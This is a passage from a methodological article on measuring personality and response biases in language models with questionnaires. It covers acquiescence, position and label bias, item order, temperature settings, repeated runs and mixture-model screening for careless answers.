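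Five models out of 56 is 9%, an ordinary share of careless respondents for a human sample. The rest of the data show that removing these five, as an analyst might with human data, would not leave 51 attentive models.

### A pull towards one end of the scale

The 300-item inventory measures five broad traits with roughly equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. Neuroticism, for example, has 33 forward-keyed items such as "I worry about things" and 27 reverse-keyed items such as "I keep my cool". Meyer and colleagues computed the correlation between the mean answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items, separately for the models and for 20,993 people who had completed the same inventory. The correlation is negative when answers mainly reflect the trait and positive when they mainly reflect response bias.

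| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models, without the constant ones | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

Removing the constant models weakens the correlations but does not change their sign. Bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of the differences between people, according to the formula in the previous section.

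Because these shares describe differences between respondents, they could be high even for mildly biased models if all the models had nearly the same personality. This might happen if developers trained every assistant to be equally friendly and calm. The trait estimates do not fit this explanation well, since such training should put the models far above the midpoint on agreeableness and far below it on neuroticism, but they clustered near the midpoint on every trait.

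The bias is also larger in models than in people. Averaged over the personality and risk instruments that contain both kinds of item, it was .09 for the average human profile, .23 for the ten proprietary models and .48 for the open ones. The human figure somewhat understates individual bias, because opposite biases cancel out when people are averaged. Compared with the median individual, the proprietary models had about the same bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion. The ten proprietary models, which included Claude and GPT-5.4 models from spring 2026, are too few for firm conclusions about proprietary models in general.

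Among the 46 open models, which range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones tended to have slightly less bias, with correlations between size and bias of −.14 to −.25 depending on the trait. None of these correlations was statistically significant. But with 46 models, a correlation has to reach about −.29 to be significant at the 5% level, so the data are compatible with either a modest decline in bias as size increases or no decline.

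#### Why the bias can look like reliability

Bias of this kind can make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Suppose each model's answers to the six adjectives consist only of its own bias and noise, each with a variance of 1. Any two raw answers then correlate at .5. If all six adjectives were forward-keyed, the average correlation would be .5 and Cronbach's alpha would be .86, which most researchers would accept as good reliability. With three reverse-keyed adjectives, the models answer the same way, but recoding changes the correlation to −.5 for nine of the 15 pairs. The average drops to −.1 and alpha to −1.2.

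Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 instruments, five from the personality inventory and 24 from a set of risk questionnaires and choice tasks. Among models, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items. Alpha ranged from .85 to .96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, but it was negative on balanced ones, reaching −.52 on one choice task. Among people, this relationship was weaker, at −.41, and items on balanced instruments still had clearly positive correlations with each other.

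The researchers then tested whether the relationship depended on the procedure. They showed the models earlier items or withheld them, took the answer from generated text or directly from the model's probabilities, and presented the answer scale in normal or reversed order. The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95 in all ten conditions and was similar for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters. Negation does not explain the results either. Language models often mishandle words like "not", but dropping the reverse-keyed personality items that contain a negation changed the correlations in the table by at most .08.

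#### The direction of the bias

The best-known human response bias is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Early tests suggested that language models shared it. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave three models a 50-item personality questionnaire and subtracted the average recoded answer to the reverse-keyed items from the average answer to the forward-keyed ones. This difference is twice the bias estimate that Meyer and colleagues use. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, equivalent to biases of 0.3 and 0.75 points on the five-point scale. The average among 1,015,342 people was close to zero. GPT-4's value was higher than 89% of the people's, which is unusual but within the human range.

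Later work with more models does not support a general tendency to agree. In the panel of 56, some models leaned towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes an experiment by Braun with 37,975 variations of survey-style questions, in which models leaned towards "No" in English. It also reports that current models, including those that reason before answering, can still be extremely biased towards one of the two answers.

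Meyer and colleagues argue that two common explanations, flattery of the user and socially desirable answering, do not account for the bias in models' answers. Flattery should produce a one-sided lean towards agreement. Socially desirable answering should raise agreeableness and lower neuroticism, which would appear in the trait scores rather than as bias. Noise does not explain the bias either, because each model's bias keeps its direction and approximate size, at least within one questionnaire. The bias is less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks, so an estimate from a personality inventory may not apply to a gambling task.

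The human pattern closest to this is a careless preference for one region of the scale, which is strong in a minority of people and weak in most others. Among models, the preference is widespread, varies by degree and can coexist with answers that partly follow the content. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) show how much answers can still depend on content. They analysed how models rated words on 14 dimensions such as morality and emotional tone. After they separated out the consensus among models and each model's general lean towards high or low ratings, model-specific judgements of particular words still explained 4.8% to 34.0% of the variance.

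Contreras also obtained less biased answers with items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing requests. In the final questionnaire, the forward- and reverse-keyed items for the same trait differed by at most 0.22 points. A model may answer more consistently about disclaimers than about parties. But Contreras kept only 100 of the 240 agreement items, choosing those that fitted the factors well, and two of the five scales had few reverse-keyed items. The small differences are therefore weak evidence of how models would answer an unselected set of items.

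### Position bias

On the standard five-point scale, a model that keeps answering 4 may be biased toward the fourth position in the list, the symbol "4" or the word "agree". This scale cannot separate these explanations because all three features belong to the same option, but two changes to the format can. One reverses the list but keeps each number with its wording, so "5, strongly agree" comes first. The other renumbers the options so that 1 means "strongly agree" and 5 means "strongly disagree".

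| What attracts the model | Standard format | List printed backwards | Options renumbered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth place in the list | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| The number 4 | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| The word "agree" | Agree | Agree | Agree |

People have position biases too. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) summarises survey research reporting that people tend to choose early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. It also cites a dissenting view that the effect hardly matters in self-report questionnaires. A careless respondent who always ticks the first box shows an extreme form of the same tendency.

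Language models' response biases vary in both size and direction. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models for five human response biases, including by reversing the order of the options in 271 opinion questions. No model matched the direction of the human bias in all five cases. Misspellings that leave people's answers unchanged also affected all nine models. By contrast, *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a 2025 test with World Values Survey questions in which changes to the wording and the options shifted models' answers in ways that mirrored human biases.

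Several recent tests found large order effects in small and medium-sized models. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale changed the average answer by about 20% of the scale's length, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The model favoured later options, whereas people favour earlier ones when they read. It had only 3.5 billion parameters, which may explain why the effect was so large. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found systematic order effects in every model it tested on 134 four-option opinion questions.

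A model's answer also depends on how researchers extract it. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, asked ten open models to predict how a described person would vote or answer political questions. They listed the options in original and reversed order, with and without letters, and measured agreement between the four versions with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

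| How the answer was obtained | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first word or symbol | .34 | .23 | .27 |
| Forced choice among the valid answers | .18 | .49 | .74 |
| Free text, which the model then classified | .20 | .54 | .76 |

Format affected the larger models' answers far less when the models wrote out a valid answer than when researchers read the probabilities of the answer's first word or symbol. Some of the position and label bias in the literature may therefore come from how researchers read the answers. The task also favoured consistent answers, because a description of a voter's party and ideology gives the model a reason to choose one option, whereas a personality item given without a description may not.

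### Label bias

Language models can prefer particular letters or symbols, unlike the human respondents described in earlier sections. This preference can be stronger than position bias. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models still favoured the option labelled "A" when "A" no longer came first. Didenko and colleagues report similar evidence from Zheng and colleagues, who gave models 1,000 four-option questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters. One Llama model chose "A" 34.6% of the time and "D" 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 chose "C" most often, at 32.3%. Moving the letters to other positions barely changed the imbalance, but removing them cut GPT-3.5's imbalance score from 5.5 to 1.0 and another model's from 28.7 to 13.7.

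Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, compared the effect of option labels with that of other parts of the prompt. They gave 13 small open models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) a 44-item personality inventory and a questionnaire on dark traits such as narcissism, with each prompt assigning one of five personas. For each persona, they used an existing description and four equivalent rewrites. They also used five versions of the instruction, five wordings of each item and five sets of option labels (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e and x1–x5). Combining these gave 3,125 prompts per item, and only the choice of persona should have changed the answers.

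They recorded the probability of each option and measured the distance between two sets of probabilities in steps on the answer scale. If one prompt puts all the probability on 3 and another puts it all on 4, the distance is 1. If only half the probability moves from 3 to 4, the distance is 0.5. On the personality inventory, equivalent prompts for the same persona were on average 0.50 to 1.05 steps apart, depending on the model. Changing the symbols or instructions could therefore turn a neutral answer into agreement.

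In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols affected the answers more than rewording the item or the persona. Llama models were especially sensitive to symbols and Qwen models to instructions. The smallest Llama model hardly reacted to some parts of the prompt, which the researchers interpret as a failure to process those parts rather than as robustness. An index that measured only how stable the answers were would give such a model a good score.

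The researchers also calculated how much of the explained variation came from the four parts of the prompt that should not matter, rather than the persona. This share exceeded 50% for many items, and for some items even in models with 14 billion parameters. Because the share combines four sources of variation, it would be 80% if all five explained equal amounts, and at 50% the persona explains as much as the other four together. The short persona descriptions may also contain too little information about the traits to produce different answers. Even so, the other four sources should have explained close to nothing.

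Schwager and colleagues studied labels and wording but did not test reversed option order, so their results don't show whether the models had a position bias. They also tested only small models, with reasoning turned off.

### Both biases in current models

Larger and newer models still have format biases, but the kind and size vary. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations with moral dilemmas, collecting 1.35 million answers. For each dilemma, Huang asked separately whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it. A consistent respondent who says yes to the first says no to the second, much as an attentive person gives opposite answers to "talkative" and "silent".

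Reversing the printed order of "yes" and "no" separates the effect of position from the effect of the word. Another series replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B and independently varied what each label meant. This isolates a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes, regardless of word, label or position. Each effect runs from −1 to +1. Negative values indicate a bias towards "no" or the last option, and positive values in the final column indicate a bias towards affirming.

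| Model | Total yes/no effect | Due to the word | Due to position | Affirming, with neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −.91 | −.70 | −.21 | +.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −.74 | −.40 | −.33 | +.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, reasoning off | −.08 | −.03 | −.05 | +.42 |

The two Claude models, for which some answers were unusable, were biased towards the word "no" and the last option. Their near-zero values with neutral labels show they had no general tendency to reject what the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna appeared almost unbiased in the yes/no format, but with neutral labels it had the strongest tendency to affirm of all the configurations. In a yes/no question, a bias towards affirming and a bias against the word "yes" could cancel out. Affirming both "approve" and "oppose" is the closest match to human acquiescence in these data, although Huang warns against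 reading it as a failure of logic or as flattery, since no user had stated an opinion.

Every configuration had at least one measurable bias, and newer models were not consistently less biased. In the yes/no format, the Gemini models favoured the first option, while the Claude models with a sizeable position bias favoured the last. The direction could reverse within the same model when the options had other labels. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small effects of every kind. Format mattered much less when the models rated each action on a scale from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. Equivalent versions of the rating task differed by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1, while equivalent yes/no questions differed by as much as 0.9.

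*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found little order or label bias. Placing an option first raised its share by only 2.1 percentage points, and changing which letter stood for which answer made no difference. In 82.7% of model-question pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 repetitions, 12 of which reversed the order of the options. The main exception was GPT-5 mini, which favoured the last option by 23.3 points in yes/no questions but the first by 15.8 points when it restated its view in its own words.

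The two sets of results may differ because the questions left different amounts of room for doubt. Huang models the probability of choosing one side of a dilemma as

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ ± m)/s])

where θ is how strongly the model favours that side, m is the pull of the format and s is how gradually the answer shifts as θ changes. The sign of m depends on which version of the question the model receives. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, an undecided model (θ = 0) chooses that side 88% of the time in one version and 12% in the other. A model with a clear view (θ = 0.8) chooses it more than 99% of the time in both. A strong bias can therefore go unnoticed in questions to which a model has a firm answer.

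Many personality items ask about experiences a language model does not have, such as going to parties or lying awake at night, so it has no firm basis for an answer. If format affects answers more when a model is less certain, these items should be particularly vulnerable. In 2023, however, Tjuatja and colleagues found that changing a question was unlikely to have a significant effect on models that were less certain of their original answers. They tested older models on opinion questions, so their result does not settle the matter for current models.

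### The order of the items

Item order can affect a model's answer only if its prompt includes earlier items. For their main results, Meyer and colleagues presented each item in a new conversation, so item order cannot have caused the bias in those results. When researchers keep the whole questionnaire in one conversation, every answer becomes part of the prompt for the next item.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), gave 25 open models two standard personality questionnaires in 250 random orders. They set the temperature to zero, so the order was meant to be the only thing that changed. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation of individual answers across orders exceeded 0.3 points on the five-point scale, and smaller models varied more. A standard deviation of 0.3 is moderate for one item,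 equivalent to a model answering 4 in 90% of the orders and 3 in the other 10%.

Seeing the earlier items made answers more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and more consistent in the four larger ones. In a separate comparison at a temperature of 0.6, which adds some randomness to the answers, models (including two Claude models) also gave more variable answers when they reasoned first. The researchers suggest that this happens because a model produces different justifications on different runs, which lead it to different answers.

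The results for random orders show that a model's answers depend on what came before, but not that they get worse towards the end. This is closer to a person looking at the previous answer and repeating it than to one losing concentration and answering the last pages badly. A model with the conversation history in its prompt can copy its earlier answers, so greater consistency in that setting could come from copying as well as from a stable self-description.

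### Near-random output

A model whose answers look random may always be choosing the option labelled "A". When the researcher shuffles the five options separately for each item, "A" stands for each answer about equally often, so the model appears to choose at random. If the options stay in the same order, the same model gives the same answer to every item and looks like a straightliner.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found something close to this when they averaged over all orders of the options. Models trained only on large amounts of text gave almost equal probability to every answer, whatever the question. Models with further training to follow instructions varied more between questions, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to equal shares on only six of 25 questions. This result is less damning because the questions asked about things a model doesn't have, such as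 a sex, an income or health insurance, so equal probabilities are a reasonable response without a persona.

Psychologists also check whether respondents contradict themselves. *MindShift* (2025) gave models the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long clinical questionnaire with a built-in scale for inconsistent answers to related items. Models that scored above 80 on that scale, the traditional limit for people, gave untrustworthy results, while those below it had high Cronbach's alpha. This is the nearest equivalent to a human check for random responding. But a high inconsistency score does not show what caused the contradictions, and response bias can also produce a high alpha.

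Answers vary randomly when the temperature is above zero, because the software draws each one from the model's probabilities. This effect can be small compared with the differences between models. In Contreras's study, every item received varying answers over 30 runs, but the models' scores still correlated at .965 or higher from run to run. A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical output. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of a large open model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The variation came from how the software processed requests in batches, and it disappeared when the experimenters changed that software.

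A researcher can give a language model the same prompt repeatedly, then change only the order or the labels. This isn't possible with a person who answers at random, because they can't fill in the questionnaire again in the same state of mind. Differences between answers to identical prompts come from chance, while differences that appear consistently after a change of format come from order or label bias, even if both look equally random on a single answer sheet.

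## Collecting the answers so that order bias can be seen

In a survey of people, each answer sheet normally comes from a different person. A language model can complete the same questionnaire any number of times, in its default state or as an invented person, and with the options in any order. Researchers therefore have to decide what each row of data represents before they can interpret a flag on that row.

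### What one answer sheet represents

| One answer sheet is | Sheets differ mainly in | A flag suggests that |
|---|---|---|
| A model in its default state | The models' training | The model's answers do not follow the items under this prompt |
| A persona | The description of the persona | The description did not control the answers |
| A prompt variant | The instruction, labels or option order | This format outweighs the items for this model |
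| A repeated run | Chance | The model has a stable tendency, if most of its runs receive a flag |

Meyer and colleagues treated each of their 56 models as one respondent in its default state, because they consider default behaviour most relevant to how people use models. They counted the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as two respondents because each was trained separately. Related models may still answer similarly, so 56 models probably provide less information than 56 unrelated people would.

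Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, also treated each of 17 models as an individual. They decided against factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha because both require a properly constructed sample, and it is unclear what such a sample of language models would be. The same objection applies to mixture models. A finding that 10% of 56 language models are careless applies only to those 56, whereas the same finding in a well-chosen sample of people would help us estimate how common carelessness is in the population they came from.

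Personas provide many more rows. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes a benchmark in which language models answered as 100 simulated respondents, once each, for comparison with a Lithuanian organisational sample of 263 people. But all the personas of one model share its format bias. If that bias is strong, nearly all the answer sheets are biased in the same direction, and the sample contains no attentive group for the mixture model to identify. Schwager and colleagues point out that the prompt in such a study is both the measuring instrument and the respondent, so a researcher who rewrites it may be changing either one.

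A persona can also make answers inconsistent. When Tosato and colleagues gave models a persona based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia, the answers varied more across item orders than the default assistant's did. The answers varied less when the persona was a Buddhist monk. A higher flag rate for the clinical persona could therefore mean that the model followed the persona's description.

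When a model answers several prompt variants, comparing its results across them matters more than any single flag. If the screen flags the model only when the answer options are labeled with letters, the letters are the likely cause.

A flag on one repeated run is weak evidence, because some runs will cross the cutoff by chance if the language model's careless probability is close to it. If the screen flags 28 of 30 runs, the language model has a stable tendency to answer carelessly under that prompt, but this still counts as only one finding about one model.

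### Why repeated runs are not extra respondents

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, one response to one item in one session, from the unit of analysis, the level at which the researcher draws conclusions. A researcher who averages 20 runs per model has made 20 observations of each, but the unit of analysis is the model. Lin compares this to a reading experiment in which one participant reads 40 sentences. Counting those 40 observations as 40 participants is an error called pseudoreplication.

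*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated runs of one model cannot show how models differ, because they all share that model's parameters and training. Even if runs in fresh contexts are independent draws from the model's distribution of answers, more runs only give more information about that model.

By a standard formula, R runs from each of n models are equivalent to about nR / [1 + (R − 1)ρ] independent rows, where ρ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between models. With 25 models, 30 runs each and a ρ of .9, the 750 rows are equivalent to about 28. A standard error calculated as if there were 750 independent respondents would be about five times too small. Contreras collected 30 runs per model, split them into two halves of 15, and weighted each row by 1/15 in the factor analysis so that every model counted once.

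Unequal numbers of runs also distort the class shares. If a researcher runs one biased model 100 times and 20 unbiased models once each, about 83% of the rows are biased even though only one of the 21 models is.

Runs of a single model also pose a problem for factor models if each item is asked in a fresh conversation, because only the run number connects the answers within a run. The researcher could swap the answers to "bold" in runs 7 and 12, and the data would be just as plausible. Answers to different items should therefore be uncorrelated across the runs, however strong the model's traits or biases are, which leaves a factor model no correlations to explain. The correlations have to come from differences between models, personas or formats.

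#### Temperature zero

At temperature zero, the language model always takes the most probable next word or symbol, so a second run should reproduce the first. Thirty copies of an answer sheet contain no more information than one, but the mixture software will count them as 30 respondents who agree perfectly.

In practice the copies may differ slightly because of how the software batches requests. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, in tests on several processors, this variation mattered least for short answers and for probabilities close to 0 or 1. A one-digit questionnaire answer should therefore change mainly when two options are almost tied. Lin considers unannounced model updates a greater threat to reproducibility, and also warns that querying at temperature zero does not test whether the answers depend on the wording of the prompt or on the technical settings.

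Temperature zero also hides near-ties. A model that gives 51% of the probability to "agree" and 49% to "disagree" will answer "agree" every time. Repeated runs at a higher temperature would reveal the split, and some current models don't allow temperature zero. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* documentation, that Anthropic model accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or no specified temperature.

Lin suggests that researchers can keep sampling until the 95% confidence interval for the average score is narrow enough, for example ±0.2 on a five-point scale. If the score has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, reaching ±0.2 takes about 24 runs. Each run must produce a new reply, but some research software stores replies and returns the old one when a prompt is repeated, so Lin advises turning this storage off.

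### Choosing the items

Because the screen relies on contradictions between forward- and reverse-keyed items, each trait needs roughly equal numbers of both. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) gave language models the HEXACO-100, a personality inventory in which 50 of the 100 items are reverse-keyed. The 44-item inventory used in several of the studies above has only 16. An inventory can also be balanced overall but unbalanced within a trait, so researchers should count the items for each trait separately.

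Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items should also be real opposites. One of Contreras's forward-keyed items for verbosity is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". A reverse-keyed one is "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question". A long-winded model whose users ask complicated questions could agree with both without contradicting itself, yet the screen would count this as bias. Pairs like "organized" and "disorganized" are less likely to cause this error.

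Items that every model answers the same way are of little use. For this reason, Contreras avoided "always" and "never", and also avoided asking models to admit to doing something "unnecessarily", because they uniformly disagree. Adding good items makes the bias estimate more precise. If each answer contains random noise with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the bias estimate is .41 with a balanced six-item scale and .20 with 24 items.

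A format bias should affect a model's answers across traits, so measuring several traits makes the bias easier to recognise. Mixing several kinds of question in one scale is riskier. Contreras measured the same tendencies with agreement items and with short scenarios that offered four courses of action, and the models' rankings on the two sets were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07. In a factor model that pooled the two sets, this disagreement would appear as noise or as a second trait.

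Researchers disagree about whether to reword questionnaire items. Lin recommends paraphrasing well-known items, since a model may have seen the originals and their usual answers in training. Meyer and colleagues kept the original wording, which let them compare the models' answers directly with those of thousands of people. Tosato and colleagues rewrote items to suit language models, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers varied as much as before. A researcher who can run both versions can treat them as prompt variants and check whether the same models are flagged.

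### Fresh context or running conversation

Meyer and colleagues, Contreras, and Jung and colleagues presented each item without the earlier ones, at least in their main analyses, so the language model could not copy its previous answers. Presenting items separately also suits the mixture models, most of which assume that only the factor connects a respondent's answers within a class. If a language model answers 4 to "bold" because it has just answered 4 to "extroverted", the answers are connected in another way, which may look like a trait or a bias in the results.

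A running conversation is closer to how people complete questionnaires and use chatbots. But Contreras cites earlier work in which models moved towards socially desirable answers by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the items accumulated. Researchers who choose a running conversation should shuffle the items for each sheet and record their order. If "silent" always comes last, they cannot distinguish the effect of the word from the effect of its position.

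Some tasks require a history of earlier answers, such as a risk task in which each round depends on the previous ones. For six such instruments, Meyer and colleagues inserted the recorded answers of 1,507 people into the prompt and read each model's probabilities for the next answer. This gave the models a realistic history without letting them build on their own earlier choices.

### Free text or token probabilities

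Researchers can let a model write its answer or read the probabilities that it assigns to the possible answers. The probabilities show the whole distribution, including near-ties, so researchers do not need to sample repeatedly. However, only seven of Contreras's 25 models provided them, and some commercial interfaces return only the most probable words or symbols.

A reply may also not begin with the answer. Ahnert and colleagues tried to solve this by adding "My answer is" before reading the probabilities, but in their largest models this raised agreement across option orders and labels only from .27 to .32. Forcing a choice among the valid answers gave .74, and asking the model to write out its reasoning before choosing gave .69. Ahnert and colleagues recommend trying such restricted output first.

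Contreras's results look more favourable to probabilities. For the seven models that provided probabilities, scores based on them correlated at .999 with averages over 30 written answers. The two findings are compatible because Contreras compared two ways of scoring the same prompt, while Ahnert and colleagues compared different formats of the same question. Probabilities can accurately predict what a model will write in one format and still change when the format changes.

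Whichever method researchers use, they should keep more than the average answer to each item. A model that answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half averages 3, the same as a model that always chooses the midpoint. A mixture IRT model also needs answers in whole categories, so it cannot use an average such as 3.4.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some replies contain no usable answer. The models in Contreras's study refused fewer than 0.1% of the items, but Contreras cites another study in which major models refused nearly 30% of the items on standard human scales. The refusal rate depends on the questions and the instructions. Jung and colleagues asked about sexism and racism, so to reduce refusals they strictly instructed the models to answer.

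Strict instructions and restricted output prevent missing data, but they also force a model to produce a number when it would otherwise have refused. If the model has no basis for choosing one, the response format may determine its answer. A researcher can check for this by asking a sample of the items without restrictions, then comparing the forced answers to the items the model refused with the forced answers to the rest.

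Tosato and colleagues took the opposite approach and discarded a whole run if it contained a single invalid answer. If 1% of answers are invalid, independently of one another, this rule removes 36% of runs on a 44-item questionnaire and 95% on a 300-item one. The surviving runs may also be unusual, since they come disproportionately from models that follow format instructions well. Recording invalid answers as missing avoids this loss. Recording them as 3s would be worse than either policy, because it would add artificial midpoint answers to the data the researcher wants to screen.

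Software that extracts the answers can create a position bias. Suppose that for each item a model repeats the scale, from "1 = strongly disagree" to "5 = strongly agree", and then answers in words. A program that takes the first number records a 1 every time, and one that takes the last number records a 5. Contreras's program looked for an answer in the requested format and, if it found none, took the last valid number. A language model then checked every extraction. Lin advises keeping the exact prompts and complete replies so that others can repeat the extraction.

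### A model that always picks the first option

A model that always picks the first option answers 1 to all six adjectives when the list is in standard order, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and 5 to all six when the researcher reverses it. The table applies Meyer and colleagues' trait and bias formulas to these answers, along with the worked example of the 2020 mixture model, in which 10% of sheets were careless.

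| Presentation | Forward-keyed answers | Reverse-keyed answers | Trait estimate | Bias estimate | Careless probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items in standard order | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | .9997 |
| All items in reversed order | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 | .9997 |
| Average of the two sheets | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | .10 |
| Only the reverse-keyed items in reversed order | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | .000004 |

Either complete sheet shows that there is a problem with the model's answers, but a researcher with only the first would conclude that the model tends to disagree, and one with only the second that it tends to agree. A researcher with both can see that the answers follow the position of the options.

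Averaging the two sheets, a natural precaution against order effects, hides the problem here. It produces a row of 3s, which looks like the profile of an unbiased model with average extraversion, even though the answers contain no information about extraversion.

The last row is the most misleading, because the model appears to be an extreme and perfectly consistent introvert. It "strongly disagrees" that it is extroverted, bold or talkative and "strongly agrees" that it is introverted, timid and silent, and the mixture model assigns a probability close to 1 that it is attentive. If the researcher reversed only the forward-keyed items instead, the same model would appear to be an extreme extrovert. This arrangement can arise by accident if a researcher reverses every second item in a questionnaire whose forward- and reverse-keyed items alternate.

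### Crossing option order with keying

The confusion arises because option order and keying change together. If both kinds of item appear in both orders, position bias can have its own term in the equation of Meyer and colleagues:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + o × p + ε

Here o is +1 in standard order and −1 in reversed order. The new term p is the pull towards the end of the list, measured in scale points, so it is negative for a model that favours early options. The remaining bias b is a preference for one end of the scale, wherever that end appears in the list.

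When all items are in standard order, p adds to the bias estimate. When only the reverse-keyed items are in reversed order, it adds to the trait estimate instead, which is how the first-option model, with a p of −2, dropped from 3 to 1. The same thing can happen to a model with a weaker preference and a real trait. Suppose one has these average answers:

| Items | Standard order | Reversed order |
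|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed | 3 | 5 |
| Reverse-keyed | 2 | 4 |

Half the difference between forward- and reverse-keyed answers is 0.5 in either order. Adding this to the midpoint of 3 gives a trait estimate of 3.5. The average of all four cells is also 3.5, half a point above the midpoint, so b is +0.5. Answers average 2.5 in standard order and 4.5 in reversed order, so p, half the difference, is −1. A researcher who asked the forward-keyed items only in standard order and the reverse-keyed items only in reversed order would have estimated the trait at 2.5 and classed a slightly outgoing model as slightly reserved.

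The four averages determine three quantities and leave one check, which is that the trait estimate should be the same in both orders. If it is not, position affects the two kinds of item differently, or some answers have reached the end of the scale.

#### Labels and the midpoint

Jung and colleagues kept each number with its wording when they reversed their scale, so b would include any preference for the number 1. Separating that preference from order bias also requires the renumbered format from the previous section. Two orders and two numberings make four versions of each item, or 1,200 prompts per model for a 300-item inventory.

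Reversing the order of the options leaves the middle one in place, so a model that always picks the third of five options answers 3 in either order and shows no visible bias. Jung and colleagues measured consistency as the share of answers that stayed the same after reversal, and this model would score 100%. The six-point scale in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* avoids the problem because it has no middle option. A model that always picks whichever option is listed third would answer 3 in standard order and 4 in reversed order. The drawback is that a model with no tendency either way must choose a side, which is one reason Contreras kept the midpoint.

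#### Reversing half the items

Meyer and colleagues suggest that reversing the answer scale on half of the items could separate bias from trait without the work of writing reverse-keyed items, but they had not tested this. Their data show only that reversing the scale on every item is not enough, because a position bias still pushes all the answers in one direction.

Reversing the option order for half the items should expose a pure position bias. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, a model that always picks the first option would give 1s to one half and 5s to the other. Its average score would be 3 instead of 1, and the gap between the halves would reveal the bias. Reversing the order would not expose a preference for the word "agree", which produces 5s in both halves and looks like a strong trait. Two Claude models in Huang's yes/no tests had a stronger bias towards a word than towards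 a position, so reverse-keyed items are still needed.

Half-reversal also makes the first-option model harder to flag, even with reverse-keyed items. If half of the regular items and half of the reverse-keyed items appear in reversed order, its answers to both kinds average 3, and its careless probability in the 2020 model stays at .10. Screening therefore works better if each model completes the whole balanced questionnaire twice, once in each order. The researcher should enter the two sheets as separate rows, weighted so that the model counts once, and average them only after screening.

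If a model can answer each item only once, the researcher should assign half of the forward-keyed and half of the reverse-keyed items to each order, and swap the halves for the next model. This requires an even number of both kinds of item, which the six adjectives do not have.

Either design requires recording the position of every choice as well as its content. For each answer, the data should include the model version, the item and its keying, the option order, the labels, the position and wording of the chosen option, and the full reply. For example, when the first-option model answers "silent" in reversed order, the entry records position 1, "strongly agree" and the value 5. Contreras randomly shuffled the options of the scenario items and saved the order each time. Without the saved order, a first-option model would be indistinguishable from one that chooses at random.

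## Fitting the model and knowing how far to trust it

Mixture software will usually divide a data set into two classes if the researcher asks for two, even if every respondent answered attentively. The researcher therefore has to determine whether the data support a second class before looking at which answer sheets belong to it.

### Coding the answers and fitting one class

Each item has one column of whole numbers from 1 to 5 that stand for the wording of the chosen option. Separate columns hold the positions.

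The 2020 model of Arias and colleagues requires answers to reverse-keyed items to be recoded, while their 2023 model and the mixture IRT model of Uglanova and colleagues require the raw answers.

The analyst then fits a single-class model, which treats everyone as attentive. This model is the baseline for the later comparison, and it also tests whether the theory of the trait fits the data. If half the items on an extraversion scale are about enjoying company and half are about taking charge, someone who loves parties but never leads gives answers that a one-trait model cannot explain. The mixture model may then put that person in the careless class even though they read every item.

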